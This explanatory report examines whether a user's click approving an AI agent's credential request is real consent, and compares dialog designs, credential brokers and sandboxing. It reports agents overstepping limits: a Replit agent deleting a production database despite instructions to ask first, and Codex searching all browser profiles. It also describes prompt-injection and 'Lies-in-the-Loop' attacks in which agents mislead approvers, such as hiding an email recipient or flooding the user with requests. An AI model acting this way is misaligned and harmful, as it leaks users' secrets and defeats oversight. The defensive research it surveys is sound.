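1. A person with authority made the decision.
2. The request disclosed the effect.
3. Refusing was a real option.
4. The requester named in the request was the true one.

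The conclusion is reasonable if all four are true, but the click doesn't establish them. Social engineers target people who have the authority to approve access, so a successful attack also ends with an authorised person clicking Allow.

**A person with authority decided.** On a personal Mac, the user owns the saved passwords and has typed the keychain password, so it's hard to think of anyone better placed to decide. Human approval also means someone can answer for the decision. Casa quotes a 1979 IBM presentation which argued that a computer can't be held accountable and so must never make a management decision.

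A person may not be authorized to share everything their password unlocks. An employee may be allowed to export figures from a dashboard but not to give a script the payroll login saved in the same browser. macOS can't check this, because it verifies the password but has no record of the company's rules.

An agent's request may also have been approved without a person deciding. Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* that an assisted mode became generally available on 26 October 2026 in Copilot, the coding assistant made by Microsoft's code-hosting company, GitHub. In this mode, a language model evaluates the agent's requests to run commands, open web addresses or access files. It approves those it classes as clearly safe and leaves the rest to the user. Users who switch the mode on have delegated these decisions, but companies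 can set the default mode, so some users may never have made that choice.

**The request disclosed the effect.** A Keychain dialog correctly names the program and the item, and an agent approval request normally shows the command. Users who don't understand what they see can refuse, or follow Casa's advice and ask someone who does. No prompt can list every possible consequence, and hardly any approvals would be valid if users had to understand everything.

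The objection is that seeing a name or a command doesn't tell users what approving it will do. The name "Chrome Safe Storage" doesn't convey that every saved password is at stake, and the survey evidence suggests that many people who would refuse to share sensitive data could approve such a request without realising what it exposes. What runs can also differ from what the request displayed, and Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) reports that Mozilla's researchers recommend that agents show what a command will actually execute.

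Tool labels can also mislead users. GitHub offers a server that lets AI programs use its data and functions with the user's own credentials. According to GitHub, the descriptions of the server's tools, such as a "read-only" mark, are advisory, and GitHub does not enforce them. It does enforce the limit on what the user's access token can reach. A user who approves a request because of a reassuring label may be relying on the advisory description instead of the enforced limit.

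**Refusing was a real option.** The dialog has a Deny button, and in the dashboard example the user could still fetch the figures by hand, which would be inconvenient but possible. People do refuse. The maintainer in AISI's report did, and Casa's employee stopped an agent that was already at work.

A refusal is less useful if it applies only to one attempt. If the user denies access to the key, an agent still trying to finish its task may find another way to get the same login, possibly one that needs no approval. Users also can't refuse if the agent never asks. Casa cites an agent from the coding platform Replit that deleted a production database and afterwards wrote that it had ignored an instruction to always ask permission. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the agent did delete the database. So this premise usually holds for a single security dialog but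 is more doubtful for a whole session.

The dialog named the true requester. Another program can't simply claim to be "security", so the name is reliable in that sense, but it doesn't identify who started the tool.

Planted text makes this worse because the request really comes from the outsider who wrote the text. Even a dialog that named the agent would be incomplete, since it can't name the outsider, and the agent may not have recognised the text as someone else's instruction.

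In the dashboard example, the first and third premises probably hold, the second fails, and the fourth is true only of the program. The user authorised the release in the sense that macOS checks, since the approval was genuine and no protection malfunctioned, but they didn't agree to give a script every saved login. Someone investigating a leak needs to distinguish these two senses of authorisation, and a log that records only the click won't help much with that. PointGuard AI recommends audit logs that nobody can alter, but such a log would also have to include what the agent told the user before the click.

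### Where makers draw the line

GitHub states its position most directly in the rules of its bug bounty, which pays researchers for reporting security flaws: "Copilot proposes; you decide." If Copilot describes a change to a project and the user accepts it or runs the result, GitHub treats the outcome as following from the user's decision. If a researcher reports that outside text influenced a suggestion the user then approved, GitHub classes the report as prompt injection and doesn't pay for it. It may pay if the change went ahead without the confirmation normally required.

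This limit is reasonable because GitHub already acknowledges that untrusted text may influence what Copilot produces, and paying for every new demonstration would bring in many reports of a known weakness. A missing confirmation, by contrast, is a specific fault that GitHub can fix. GitHub also accepts reports of its cloud-based agent reaching a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment, so it doesn't leave all the responsibility to the user.

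But the rule gives a lot of weight to the user's acceptance, and the user may be relying on Copilot's own description of the change. The rule makes no exception for wrong descriptions, so an approval that meets all three conditions for social engineering could still count as the user's decision. However, bounty rules only determine which reports a company will pay for, not who is to blame for a leak.

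GitHub executive Marcelo Oliveira took a slightly broader view of responsibility in an interview with Help Net Security, *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI* (2026). The interviewer asked who is responsible if an AI-written security fix introduces a new flaw: the developer who merged it, the security team that switched the feature on, or GitHub. Oliveira replied that GitHub is accountable for the quality of its suggestions and that customers decide what gets merged. His answer doesn't settle who is responsible when a customer accepts a bad suggestion in good faith. He also said that every proposed fix should explain the risk it addresses and include evidence that it works. He was talking about code, but a similar standard for credential requests would make the second premise much easier to defend.

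Makers of coding agents sometimes point to a choice the user made before any approval. In October 2026, the security company Adversa AI reported that GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, could leak a developer's secrets. In *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, the technology adviser Heaton (2026) writes that GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability. In Heaton's summary, GitHub told the news site The Register that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. Heaton takes this to mean that what an agent reads and what it can reach are the customer's problem.

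Microsoft gave a comparable answer a year earlier about Copilot Chat, the assistant in its code editor. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records that on 3 October 2025 Microsoft didn't consider the reported behaviour a security vulnerability, because it matched the intended design of workspace trust, the editor's feature for marking a project folder as trusted. After Tenable reproduced the behaviour on 20 October, Microsoft said it was sharing the data with its engineers.

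Both replies have some merit, since the user does choose which folders to trust and which pages an agent should open. But these choices are even weaker evidence than clicking Allow that the user agreed to give the agent access to credentials. Adversa's test ran in a mode where the agent doesn't stop to ask, so nobody approved the individual action. A user who tells an agent to read a web page has agreed to that, and may not know that it could put a file of passwords at risk.

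The user may not have controlled the outcome either. Heaton reports that it depended on which model handled the session. One model leaked the secrets in half of the attempts, and two others refused. Users who let Copilot select the model automatically don't see which one they get.

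## Dialogs that state what will be released

It is fair to say that the user decided only if the user could see what they were agreeing to release. The Keychain dialog in the dashboard example didn't show that.

### What an approver needs to know

To make an informed decision about releasing a secret, the user needs to know which agent is requesting it and in which session, exactly which secret is requested, which program will receive it, what the secret will be used for, how long the permission lasts, and whether the agent will see the value. The Keychain dialog shows only the names of the item and the last program in the chain.

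Software can check some of these facts before it displays them. For others it has only the agent's word.

| What the user needs to know | What software can check | What remains a claim or a guess |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and session | The code signature of the agent's app | The name of the session and the task it belongs to |
| The exact secret | Which item the request is for | What the item opens, unless its owner has described it |
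| The program that receives it | The program's signature, or a hash of a script | What the program will do with the secret |
| The purpose | Nothing | All of it |
| The duration | When the permission ends | Whether the program keeps a copy |
| Whether the agent sees the value | Where the value goes first | Whether a command later prints it or passes it on |

In the integration between 1Password and Claude, 1Password checks the Claude app before Claude can request a login. It verifies the app's code signature, checks that the app is on a list of approved partners and confirms that Anthropic's developer team published it. 1Password can't check sessions in the same way, because the Claude app names each session itself. 1Password issues cryptographic keys for each session, so it can tell whether two requests came from the same one, but it relies on the app to name the session accurately.

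1Password trusts the agent's request even less. Claude describes what it wants to do, such as sign in to a particular website, and can add a short reason. 1Password treats every field as an untrusted claim. It uses the claims only to find matching vault items, and shows them as plain text so that a request can't imitate 1Password's own interface.

A stated reason is still worth showing, because the user can compare it with what they asked for. If they asked for sales figures and the reason is "update the payroll system", they should refuse. But a reason that fits the task is only weak evidence that the request is safe, because an agent following planted text can just as easily write "log in to the dashboard".

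Salerno and colleagues found that users also care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. Undoing the release of a secret usually means changing the secret, because withdrawing permission doesn't recover a copy. A dialog that states only when the permission ends would therefore make the release look more temporary than it is.

### One dialog, rewritten

The dialog in the dashboard example consists of one sentence, "security wants to access key 'Chrome Safe Storage' in your keychain", plus a password field and three buttons. An invented replacement could have these lines:

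1. "export.py wants the key to every password and login saved in Chrome." The old text gave the name of Apple's tool and a name that Chrome's developers had chosen for the key. The new line names the script that called the tool and explains what the key opens. It comes first because some users will read only one line.
2. "Your coding agent started this script in Terminal, in a session it calls 'Quarterly figures'." Someone with several agents running can now tell which one is responsible. The words "it calls" mark the session name as the agent's own.
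3. "The script will receive the key and can keep a copy. The agent will see anything the script prints." The old dialog had only the word "access", which could mean that macOS would use the key on the script's behalf.
4. "Reason given by the agent, not checked: 'Log in to the dashboard.'" The old dialog had no reason at all. Without the label, a user might think that macOS had confirmed this one.
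5. "This permission covers one retrieval. A copied key works for as long as Chrome keeps using it." The old button "Allow" suggested a single, limited event.
6. "Don't Allow" and "Allow Once", with "Don't Allow" as the default. In the old dialog, pressing Return after typing the password had the same effect as Allow. "Always Allow" is gone because it would approve the "security" tool, which any other script can also run.

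No single program has all this information today. macOS can identify the running programs and trace which one started which, but it has no description of what "Chrome Safe Storage" unlocks, though Chrome's developers could supply one. The agent's program would have to supply the session name and the reason, and macOS would have to show them separately from the facts it had checked itself.

The new dialog also takes longer to read, which is a burden for someone who sees many of them. The first line seems worth including regardless. Whether to include the other five depends on how often the dialog appears.

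### Agent Secret

Several developers have already built dialogs that state what will be released. In *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents*, published in June 2026, the developer Kovyrin explains why a fingerprint prompt from 1Password wasn't enough. The prompt made sense when Kovyrin had just typed a single command in one terminal, but when many agents were running at once, any of them could have triggered it. Kovyrin didn't know which agent had done so, which secrets it had requested, why it needed them or which command would get them.

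Kovyrin's answer was Agent Secret, a free program for the Mac that sits between coding agents and 1Password. A request goes through these steps:

1. The agent names the command it wants to run, the secrets the command needs and a reason. It names the secrets by reference, meaning the address of an item in the vault, so it doesn't need to know their values.
2. Agent Secret shows a native macOS dialog with the reason, the command, the folder it will run in, the 1Password account and each reference.
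3. If the user approves, Agent Secret fetches those values from 1Password and starts the command with the values in its environment variables. Only that child process receives them.
4. If the user refuses, Agent Secret releases nothing.

A project can also store a request as a profile. Kovyrin's example is for Terraform, a tool that manages online infrastructure from configuration files. The profile lists one token for the internet company Cloudflare, the reason "Terraform DNS management", and a ten-minute time limit.

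An Agent Secret approval is much narrower than approving 1Password's own command-line session, which opens a whole account for up to twelve hours. According to Agent Secret's website, users can reuse an approval only for the same command, folder, references and account, within a time limit and a set number of uses. When an agent prepares a profile, it can look up a vault item's labels and references without seeing the values.

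The user still has to guess what a secret allows, because a reference such as "Cloudflare/token" only identifies it. The token could permit reading one setting or deleting a company's whole domain configuration. The agent writes the reason shown in the dialog. A reason stored in a profile may look more official, but agents can write profiles too.

A harmless-looking command can also do something the user didn't expect, because Terraform follows the project's files, much as `cargo build` runs a project's build scripts. According to Agent Secret's website, the tool is not a sandbox and can't contain a malicious program that the user has approved. Its privacy page says the tool doesn't control what a command does with approved secrets. If the command prints a token, the agent will normally see it in the output.

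Agent Secret runs only on Macs. Kovyrin said in June that it handled single commands but not long shell sessions, couldn't create or change secrets, and worked only with 1Password. The website now also lists Bitwarden Secrets Manager.

Kovyrin reports that a team has used the tool daily for months, with dozens of approvals on busy days. The dialogs were also useful as status reports, because a request was sometimes the first sign that an agent was taking an approach Kovyrin hadn't intended. This account comes from the tool's developer, who likes it and gives no count of bad requests caught or missed. Dozens of similar dialogs a day could also cause habituation, even if each one is well written.

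### Phi's three levels of exposure

The browser Phi puts more weight on whether the agent will see the secret. Phinomenon's *Agent Password Manager* describes a feature that lets agents use logins from a Bitwarden vault. Each approval prompt names the agent, the site or item it wants and the agent's stated reason. The prompt also has one of three coloured labels:

- Green, "Autofill only": Phi fills in the login on the web page. The agent learns that this has happened but doesn't receive the username or password.
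- Orange, "Command use": the agent receives the value so that a command can use it. The agent's tools remove the value from the command's output, but Phi can't prevent the agent from keeping it.
- Red, "Full access": Phi shares the saved item with the agent, which may record it in the model's context.

The user can approve a request once, for ten minutes or always. Phi denies the request if nobody answers within 60 seconds. A standing grant covers only the level of access the user approved. For example, always allowing an agent to have a login filled in doesn't allow it to read the password.

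The orange label is the most useful of the three because it marks a difference that users could easily miss. "Let a command use the database password" sounds as if the agent never gets the password. Phinomenon states that the agent gets it and could keep it.

But the colours rank how far a secret travels, not how much harm its use could do. A green approval for a bank login lets the agent into the bank account, while a red approval for a note containing an old Wi-Fi password may be harmless. Users could wrongly learn that green means safe, so the account name has to be at least as prominent as the colour. Phinomenon's page doesn't mention any test of how users read the labels.

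Phi also has a switch that lets any agent use any saved login without asking. Phinomenon displays the switch in red and asks for confirmation, but once it is on, the user no longer has a decision to make based on the labels.

There is some evidence that users welcome a lasting permission with clear limits. *Options, Not Clicks* reports a small study in which 16 people chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions when it applied only within stated boundaries, compared with 13.3% when it covered a whole tool. A limited permission is safer only if its limits are sensible.

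### Why the agent shouldn't write the dialog

All of this assumes that the text in the dialog is true, but attackers can interfere with it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called "Lies-in-the-Loop", in which planted text gets an agent to show its user a misleading summary, or pads the request until the dangerous part is off the screen. The user then approves something other than what they think they are approving.

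The defence combines a trusted display with effect binding. A trusted display is a dialog drawn by a component that the agent can't alter, based on the action about to run rather than the agent's description of it. Effect binding makes the approval valid only for the exact action shown. A design needs both because otherwise the user could be misled about what they are approving, or the agent could change the command after the user clicks Allow.

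Irshad and colleagues built both parts into a browser for agents. The browser reads the real destination, recipient and amount from the web page's form, shows them in its own interface and checks them again at the moment of sending.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) develops this idea for agents that send email, make payments, change files and run commands. It starts from a European rule for online payments that requires an approval code to be tied to the amount and payee the customer sees, and to become invalid if either changes.

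In their design, the agent can't carry out an important action itself. It sends the request to a gateway, a program on a separate machine. The gateway turns the request into a standard record, Δ, which lists the tool, every argument and every recipient. It then computes

h = H(Δ)

where H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of the record. Changing even one character of Δ produces a different h.

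If its rules require approval, the gateway generates a card from Δ and shows it on the user's phone. When the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs a value computed from the approval's number, a random number that the gateway uses only once, and h. When the agent sends back the approval's number, the gateway carries out the stored Δ. If the agent also sends arguments that differ from the approved ones, the fingerprints don't match and nothing runs. The agent can't use the same approval twice.

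The card follows strict rules, most of which respond to a specific trick:

- Two different actions must never produce the same card.
- The card reveals invisible characters and shortens long values. In one test, an agent had hidden a command that downloads and runs a program behind 3,000 blank characters.
- Labels chosen by the agent stay in a separate area, so that it can't add a false line such as "Target".
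- The title lists every recipient.
- The card flags any command that contains code to run directly.
- The agent's explanation starts out folded away, under a label saying that it is untrusted.

Existing software breaks the rule about identical cards. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's server ask the user for confirmation. When Kodathala and colleagues tested it, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical confirmation requests, and both payments went through after the user's side accepted.

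Many tools for building agents also lack effect binding. Kodathala and colleagues could measure it in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed the action to be changed after approval. The researchers didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, so the result doesn't show how those products behave.

The Keychain dialog already has a trusted display because macOS draws it. With binding, if Δ contained a hash of export.py, an agent that edited the script after the approval would also need to ask again. But binding covers only the release of the key and doesn't limit what the script does with it afterward. *SUDP* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which the user approves one use of a secret for one operation, and a separate custodian performs the operation without giving the secret to the agent.

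A gateway also can control only the actions that pass through it. If an agent has an unrestricted shell and the API keys are in a plain file, the agent can read them without producing a card.

### The agent's account against a fixed card

To measure how much the display matters, Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models from nine companies act as approvers. Each model saw the user's original task and a request, which it had to approve or refuse. Of the 34 requests, 23 were attacks and 11 were harmless but looked a little unusual. The models judged each request from the agent's description alone, from the trusted card alone, and from the card with the agent's explanation attached. Each model judged every request four times in each condition, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

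In one attack, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent added a hidden copy to an outside address and left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the request when they read the description but refused it when they saw the card, which showed both addresses in its title.

The models refused 30% of all the attacks when they judged from the agent's description and 98% when they judged from the card. Every model did better with the card, and the weakest improved from 13% to 90%. With the card, the models did worst on attacks that replaced one plausible value with another in plain view, such as an account number with two digits swapped, but they still refused 88% of these.

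The card also led to more false alarms. The models refused none of the harmless requests when they read the description, but 16% when they saw the card. Most of the refusals came about because the researchers had used dummy text such as "report placeholder" for the contents of messages, and many models objected to sending a placeholder. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. A real card can also cause false alarms if it displays a correct technical detail that looks wrong.

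These results apply directly to agents whose requests go to another model for approval. As Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show that people would do as well. The models read every card in full, which many users don't do.

The researchers also simulated human approvers with simple programs. In a set of 609 attacks in which the agent falsely described its action, an approver that carefully compared the request with the task let through 54% when it was given the agent's description and 3% when it was given the card. Another approver accepted the agent's explanation whenever one was visible. The card made no difference to this approver, which still let through 54% of the attacks. When the researchers removed the explanation from the card, the figure fell to 5%.

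This is a good argument for keeping the agent's explanation short, separate and clearly labelled, and perhaps for leaving it out when the stakes are high. The language models weren't misled by the explanation once they had the card, but people might be, and the experiment couldn't show whether they would.

### How often to ask

The gateway requested approval an average of about 0.75 times per task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 depending on the kind of work. All 97 harmless tasks in this part of the test still finished. This many requests seems bearable for someone who gives an agent a few tasks a day, but coding can involve many more actions per task, and the tests didn't include ordinary programming work.

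Kodathala and colleagues then estimated what would happen if approvers got tired. They again used a program to simulate the approvers, and they assumed that each prompt in a ten-task session made the program more likely to approve the next one. Under the middle setting, 62% of attacks succeeded when the gateway asked about nothing, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees.

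The gap between 35% and 31% is too small to support a strong conclusion, and the policies' ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. Of the 31%, 25 percentage points came from actions that the gateway's rules allowed without asking. Asking less often improved the remaining decisions, but it also let through attacks that nobody saw.

An agent can also try to wear down the approver by flooding them with requests. Even with limits on the number of requests, 45% to 60% of these attacks succeeded against the simulated approver. Effect binding doesn't prevent this, because the user is approving exactly what the card shows.

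### Tests with people

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with human approvers. Eighty volunteers recruited through social media each saw one of four approval prompt designs and decided on 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. The most detailed prompt includes the user's restriction and one sentence stating that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver still has to judge whether this breaks the restriction.

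| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

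People who saw more of the relevant facts approved fewer harmful requests but refused slightly more harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from showing the facts at all. Whether the consequence sentence works better than the log is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the sentence than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

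The sentence didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either design. The sentence also has to be correct, because a user who relies on it may be less careful when it is missing or wrong. In a separate test, the software that traces these consequences detected 89.2% of violations.

None of the requests in this study concerned a credential store. About half the requests participants saw were harmful, which probably kept them more alert than someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand. Hossain and colleagues say habituation would become the main risk if violations were rare.

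*Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people to study how easily an agent can deceive its user. It recommends that warnings interrupt the user and that claims be easy to check. These recommendations can conflict when requests are frequent. At 33 seconds each, forty careful decisions a day would take about 22 minutes, which may lead users to start skimming.

### When the user understands and still has to refuse

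A clearly worded dialog can put the important fact in the first line, so users don't need to know what "Chrome Safe Storage" means, but it can't restore the attention they have lost after forty earlier requests. A new design may hold people's attention for a while just because it looks unfamiliar.

Users may approve unnecessary actions even when they read and understand the prompts. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the unnecessary ones, although the prompts were in plain language and refusing would not have delayed their tasks.

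The user in the dashboard example would have a harder choice. They would learn from the rewritten dialog that the script is requesting every password saved in Chrome, and the stated reason, logging in to the dashboard, may also be accurate. But the request is as excessive as before, and the user can only approve it or refuse and go without the export.

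## Limiting what an approval can release

Even with a clear dialog, some users will approve requests they should refuse, so it helps to limit the damage a wrong approval can do. In the dashboard example, one click exposed 200 saved passwords because the script had requested Chrome's store key. The same click would have done far less harm if it could have released only one login for one afternoon.

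A password manager can limit what an approval releases by filling in a login without giving the agent the password. The user can also run the agent in an environment that holds no personal credentials, or give it narrow permissions that expire soon. Agents can also make fewer requests, so the user can give each one more attention.

### A login the agent never sees

A credential broker is software that uses or fills in a secret for an agent without showing it to the agent. 1Password for Claude does this for website logins. In *1Password for Claude*, Cohen and Culea (2026) describe a business owner who asks Claude for a revenue summary from the payment company Stripe, a task similar to the dashboard export.

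Suppose the dashboard login is in the user's 1Password vault. The user has already paired the Claude and 1Password apps, which lets Claude make requests but doesn't release anything. The login then goes through these steps:

1. Claude reaches the dashboard's login page and asks 1Password for a login.
2. 1Password's desktop app shows a prompt with the matching vault item already selected. The user can approve it, choose another item or refuse, and confirms an approval with a fingerprint.
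3. The desktop app sends the approved item through an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension, which keeps it encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk.
4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page matches the website saved with the item, fills in the login, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it didn't, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again.
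5. The extension discards the login when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at the latest.

According to 1Password, Claude can see the titles, usernames and websites of the approved items, but not the passwords or one-time codes. The website check in the fourth step also helps if the user approves a request on a fake login page, because 1Password won't fill the dashboard password into a page at a different address.

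While Claude controls a browser tab, the extension hides its own buttons and suggestions there. Otherwise Claude could click them and fill in a login that nobody approved.

The user still has to trust several parties. 1Password relies on the Claude app to signal when a task is over. The website receives the password as it would in any login, and any script running on that page can read it too.

1Password also acknowledges that an attacker who can run code under the user's account could interfere with these protections. That exception is broad on a developer's machine, because an unsandboxed coding agent routinely runs code under the user's account. After 1Password logs Claude in to the dashboard, the browser has an ordinary session cookie, which a script with Chrome's store key could read.

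1Password for Claude doesn't yet support passkeys, and it may not work on websites that use another company's login, such as "Sign in with Google". Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes the feature as a beta for Macs and warns that AI in a browser carries risk even when the password stays hidden.

### What the agent can do once it is logged in

In October 2026, 1Password announced 1Password for Agents, which brings the same approach to personal assistants from other companies. The agent requests a login, the user approves the request, and 1Password fills in the credentials. 1Password acknowledges that, once logged in, an agent may be able to see information and take actions in the account.

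Independent coverage made the same point. *1Password Now Has A Tool For Logging Agents Into Your Accounts* explains that the tool keeps the password from being exposed, but that giving an agent control of an account is still a gamble. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* mentions agents that order the wrong product or book a holiday the user can't cancel.

So a broker protects the dashboard password but not the data it gives access to. If the user's account can delete reports as well as export them, so can the agent. The loss is still limited to one account, whereas the store key exposed 162 in the earlier calculation.

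1Password for Claude requires a new approval for each agent session, but 1Password says the frequency of approvals in 1Password for Agents may vary by integration.

The press also disagreed about which agents 1Password supported. Engadget reported that it already worked with agents from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* said that only Meta's Muse and Grok Bot were about to get support, with the OpenAI and Anthropic agents coming soon. 1Password's own page also shows only Muse and Grok Bot as rolling out.

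### Brokers for programs and commands

Coding agents often need secrets for programs rather than websites, such as a database password for an application they are building. 1Password's integration for Codex, released in May 2026, is meant for these secrets. In *1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI's Codex*, Kromhout van der Meer and Menke (2026) distinguish between letting a workflow use a credential and giving that credential to the agent.

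Codex connects to a server inside the 1Password app, which lets it create a set of secrets for a project, add to the set and list the secrets' names. 1Password says the server never returns the values, even if an agent requests them. The project's application reads the values from a .env file that appears in the project folder. The secrets are never on the disk, because 1Password passes them directly to any program that opens the file.

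The first attempt to read the file brings up a prompt, and the approval lasts until 1Password locks. Until then, according to 1Password, any process can read the file. Those processes can include commands that Codex runs as well as the application. So although the server won't give Codex the database password, an approval meant for the application may let Codex's commands read it.

eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a related mistake that could happen with a file like this. Claude starts the application, a prompt appears, and the user approves it for the application when a sub-agent, a helper working for Claude, is actually trying to read the file. The blogger knows about this risk and still considers the arrangement the best available balance between security and practicality.

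The integration's current documentation confirms that the secrets stay off the disk, but not that only one process can read them. Early coverage described stricter limits. SecurityWeek's *1Password Teams With OpenAI to Stop AI Coding Agents From Leaking Credentials* reported that 1Password issued credentials just in time, limited them to the task and kept them in memory only for the authorised process.

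Bitwarden's Agent Access, announced through Business Wire in March 2026, requires user approval more often. After the user pairs the agent with Bitwarden, the agent requests one credential over an encrypted connection, and the user approves or refuses. According to Bitwarden, the connection closes after the credential is used, and the next request needs a new approval.

Whether the agent receives the credential depends on which of two commands it uses. Innocent (2026), in *Bitwarden Agent Access*, shows that `aac connect` returns the username and password to whatever program asked for them. If that program is the agent, it receives both once the request is approved. `aac run` instead starts a second program and gives the credential only to that program, as environment variables. Innocent writes for a company that sells software-testing tools and recommends that company's product there, but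 the distinction matches Bitwarden's own advice. Bitwarden's *Agent Access* recommends `aac run` for language models and advises against putting sensitive credentials directly into AI agents.

Like Agent Secret, `aac run` can't stop the program it starts from printing the password where the agent can read it. Agent Access also works with OneCLI, a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to online services and fetches the keys they need from the vault. This setup is closer to a true broker because the agent doesn't need the key.

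The table compares the four designs according to their makers' documents.

| Integration | What the agent receives | How long one approval lasts | Who else can get the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | Title, username and website | Until the session ends, nine hours at most | The website and scripts on its login page |
| 1Password for Codex | Names of secrets | Until 1Password locks | Any process that opens the .env file, including the agent's commands |
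| 1Password for Agents | Confirmation of access | Depends on the integration | The website |
| Bitwarden Agent Access | The password with `aac connect`, only the program's output with `aac run` | One credential request | The program that `aac run` starts |

Bitwarden's version is the least mature. The company's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* calls it a very early alpha and tells people to test it with sample data, so it isn't yet a realistic choice for work passwords.

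### Keeping personal credentials out of reach

A broker protects only the secrets that an agent gets through it. The script in the dashboard example accessed Chrome's files and the Keychain directly, and it could do the same on a Mac with 1Password installed. Separation deals with this by running the agent where those files and keys are missing or blocked.

A sandbox can block access to stored credentials on the user's own account if it restricts reading. Many restrictions apply to writing, which protects the user's files from damage but doesn't protect their secrets. The sandbox also has to block requests to the Keychain, because file rules alone won't stop a program from requesting Chrome's key from macOS.

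If a command reads a secret despite other protections, network limits leave it fewer places to send that secret. OpenAI lets its own engineers' copies of Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But a command could send a password to an allowed website, for example through a form, and anything Codex reads still goes to the model.

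Codex administrators can also prevent users from switching the sandbox off. They can't make the sandbox fully independent of approvals, because Codex may ask to run a particular command outside it. If the user approves the wrong command, it can run with the user's normal access.

Running the agent in a separate system account protects better against a mistaken approval. The agent gets its own home folder and login keychain, and file permissions keep it out of the user's. If the user logs in only to the dashboard in that account's browser, a script could still request Chrome's store key and the user could click Allow, but the key would decrypt only the dashboard session instead of 200 saved passwords.

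Running the agent under a separate account is somewhat inconvenient, because the user has to share the project files between the accounts and set up any credentials the agent needs. People who get tired of this may copy over their whole SSH folder or give the agent's account administrator rights, which undoes much of the separation.

A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, separates the agent further and doesn't contain the user's Keychain. The user has to trust the software that runs the machine and be careful about shared folders, because sharing the home folder makes the credentials in it available to the agent again.

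A separate browser profile is easier to set up but protects less. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends that users first try Codex's built-in browser for public pages and websites under development, because it doesn't use their Chrome profile. An agent in such a browser can't reach the user's email by clicking. But a separate profile doesn't restrict the agent's shell. At Casa, Codex searched every browser profile on the machine, and Chrome's profiles under one Mac account share a store key.

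Mac users can also create a second keychain with its own password and keep it locked except when they need it. This suits API keys and other secrets that they store deliberately. If the agent requests one while the keychain is locked, macOS has to ask for that keychain's password, which is harder to type out of habit than the login password. The protection is weaker while the keychain is unlocked, because macOS then checks only whether it trusts the program.

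Stricter storage can also produce too many dialogs. Polencic describes a keychain that raised a dozen for a single search. Someone who has to type a password twelve times to find one item has a strong reason to move their secrets back to a plain .env file, which any of their programs can read without a prompt. They would then have less protection than before, even if each dialog was justified.

### Permissions that cover less and end sooner

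The safest secret to release is one that can't do much. Many online services let users create access tokens that work only for certain data and expire on a chosen date. If the dashboard offers such tokens, the user could create one that can only read the sales figures and expires at midnight. If the agent leaked it, someone could read those figures for a few hours, but couldn't use the token to delete a report or log in to the user's email.

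An expiry date on a token is more useful than one on the permission to fetch it, because the token's expiry also applies to every copy. If a user lets an agent fetch passwords for one afternoon, any password the agent copies still works the next day.

Limiting what an approval can release depends on the service, which has to offer narrow tokens and enforce their limits. GitHub enforces the limits on its tokens but not the reassuring labels on its tools. The user also has to work out which permissions the task needs. Someone who isn't sure may give a token every available permission and no expiry date so that the agent won't get stuck.

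Where a website has no tokens, users can limit the agent's access to the site instead. Codex's Chrome extension asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or refuse. Users can also keep lists of allowed and blocked sites in the settings. If they remove a site from the allowed list, Codex has to ask again.

The permission covers the whole site and everything the user's account can do there. A user who allows a company's internal website for one export also allows its payroll pages if they share the same address.

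Codex's own program enforces these limits, not Chrome. To install the extension, the user must accept Chrome permissions that include reading and changing all their data on all websites. Codex then restricts itself to the sites the user has approved. This design is reasonable if the program works as intended, but a fault in it could expose every site where the user is logged in. If the user turns on the "always allow browser content" setting, which OpenAI labels an elevated risk, Codex stops asking about websites.

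Browsing history is the exception. The extension has no "always allow" option for it, so permission given for one task doesn't carry over to the next. The history can include activity from the user's other devices, and a misleading web page can make Codex more likely to copy it somewhere it shouldn't go. The same rule would make sense for a browser's store key, which gives access to far more than browsing history.

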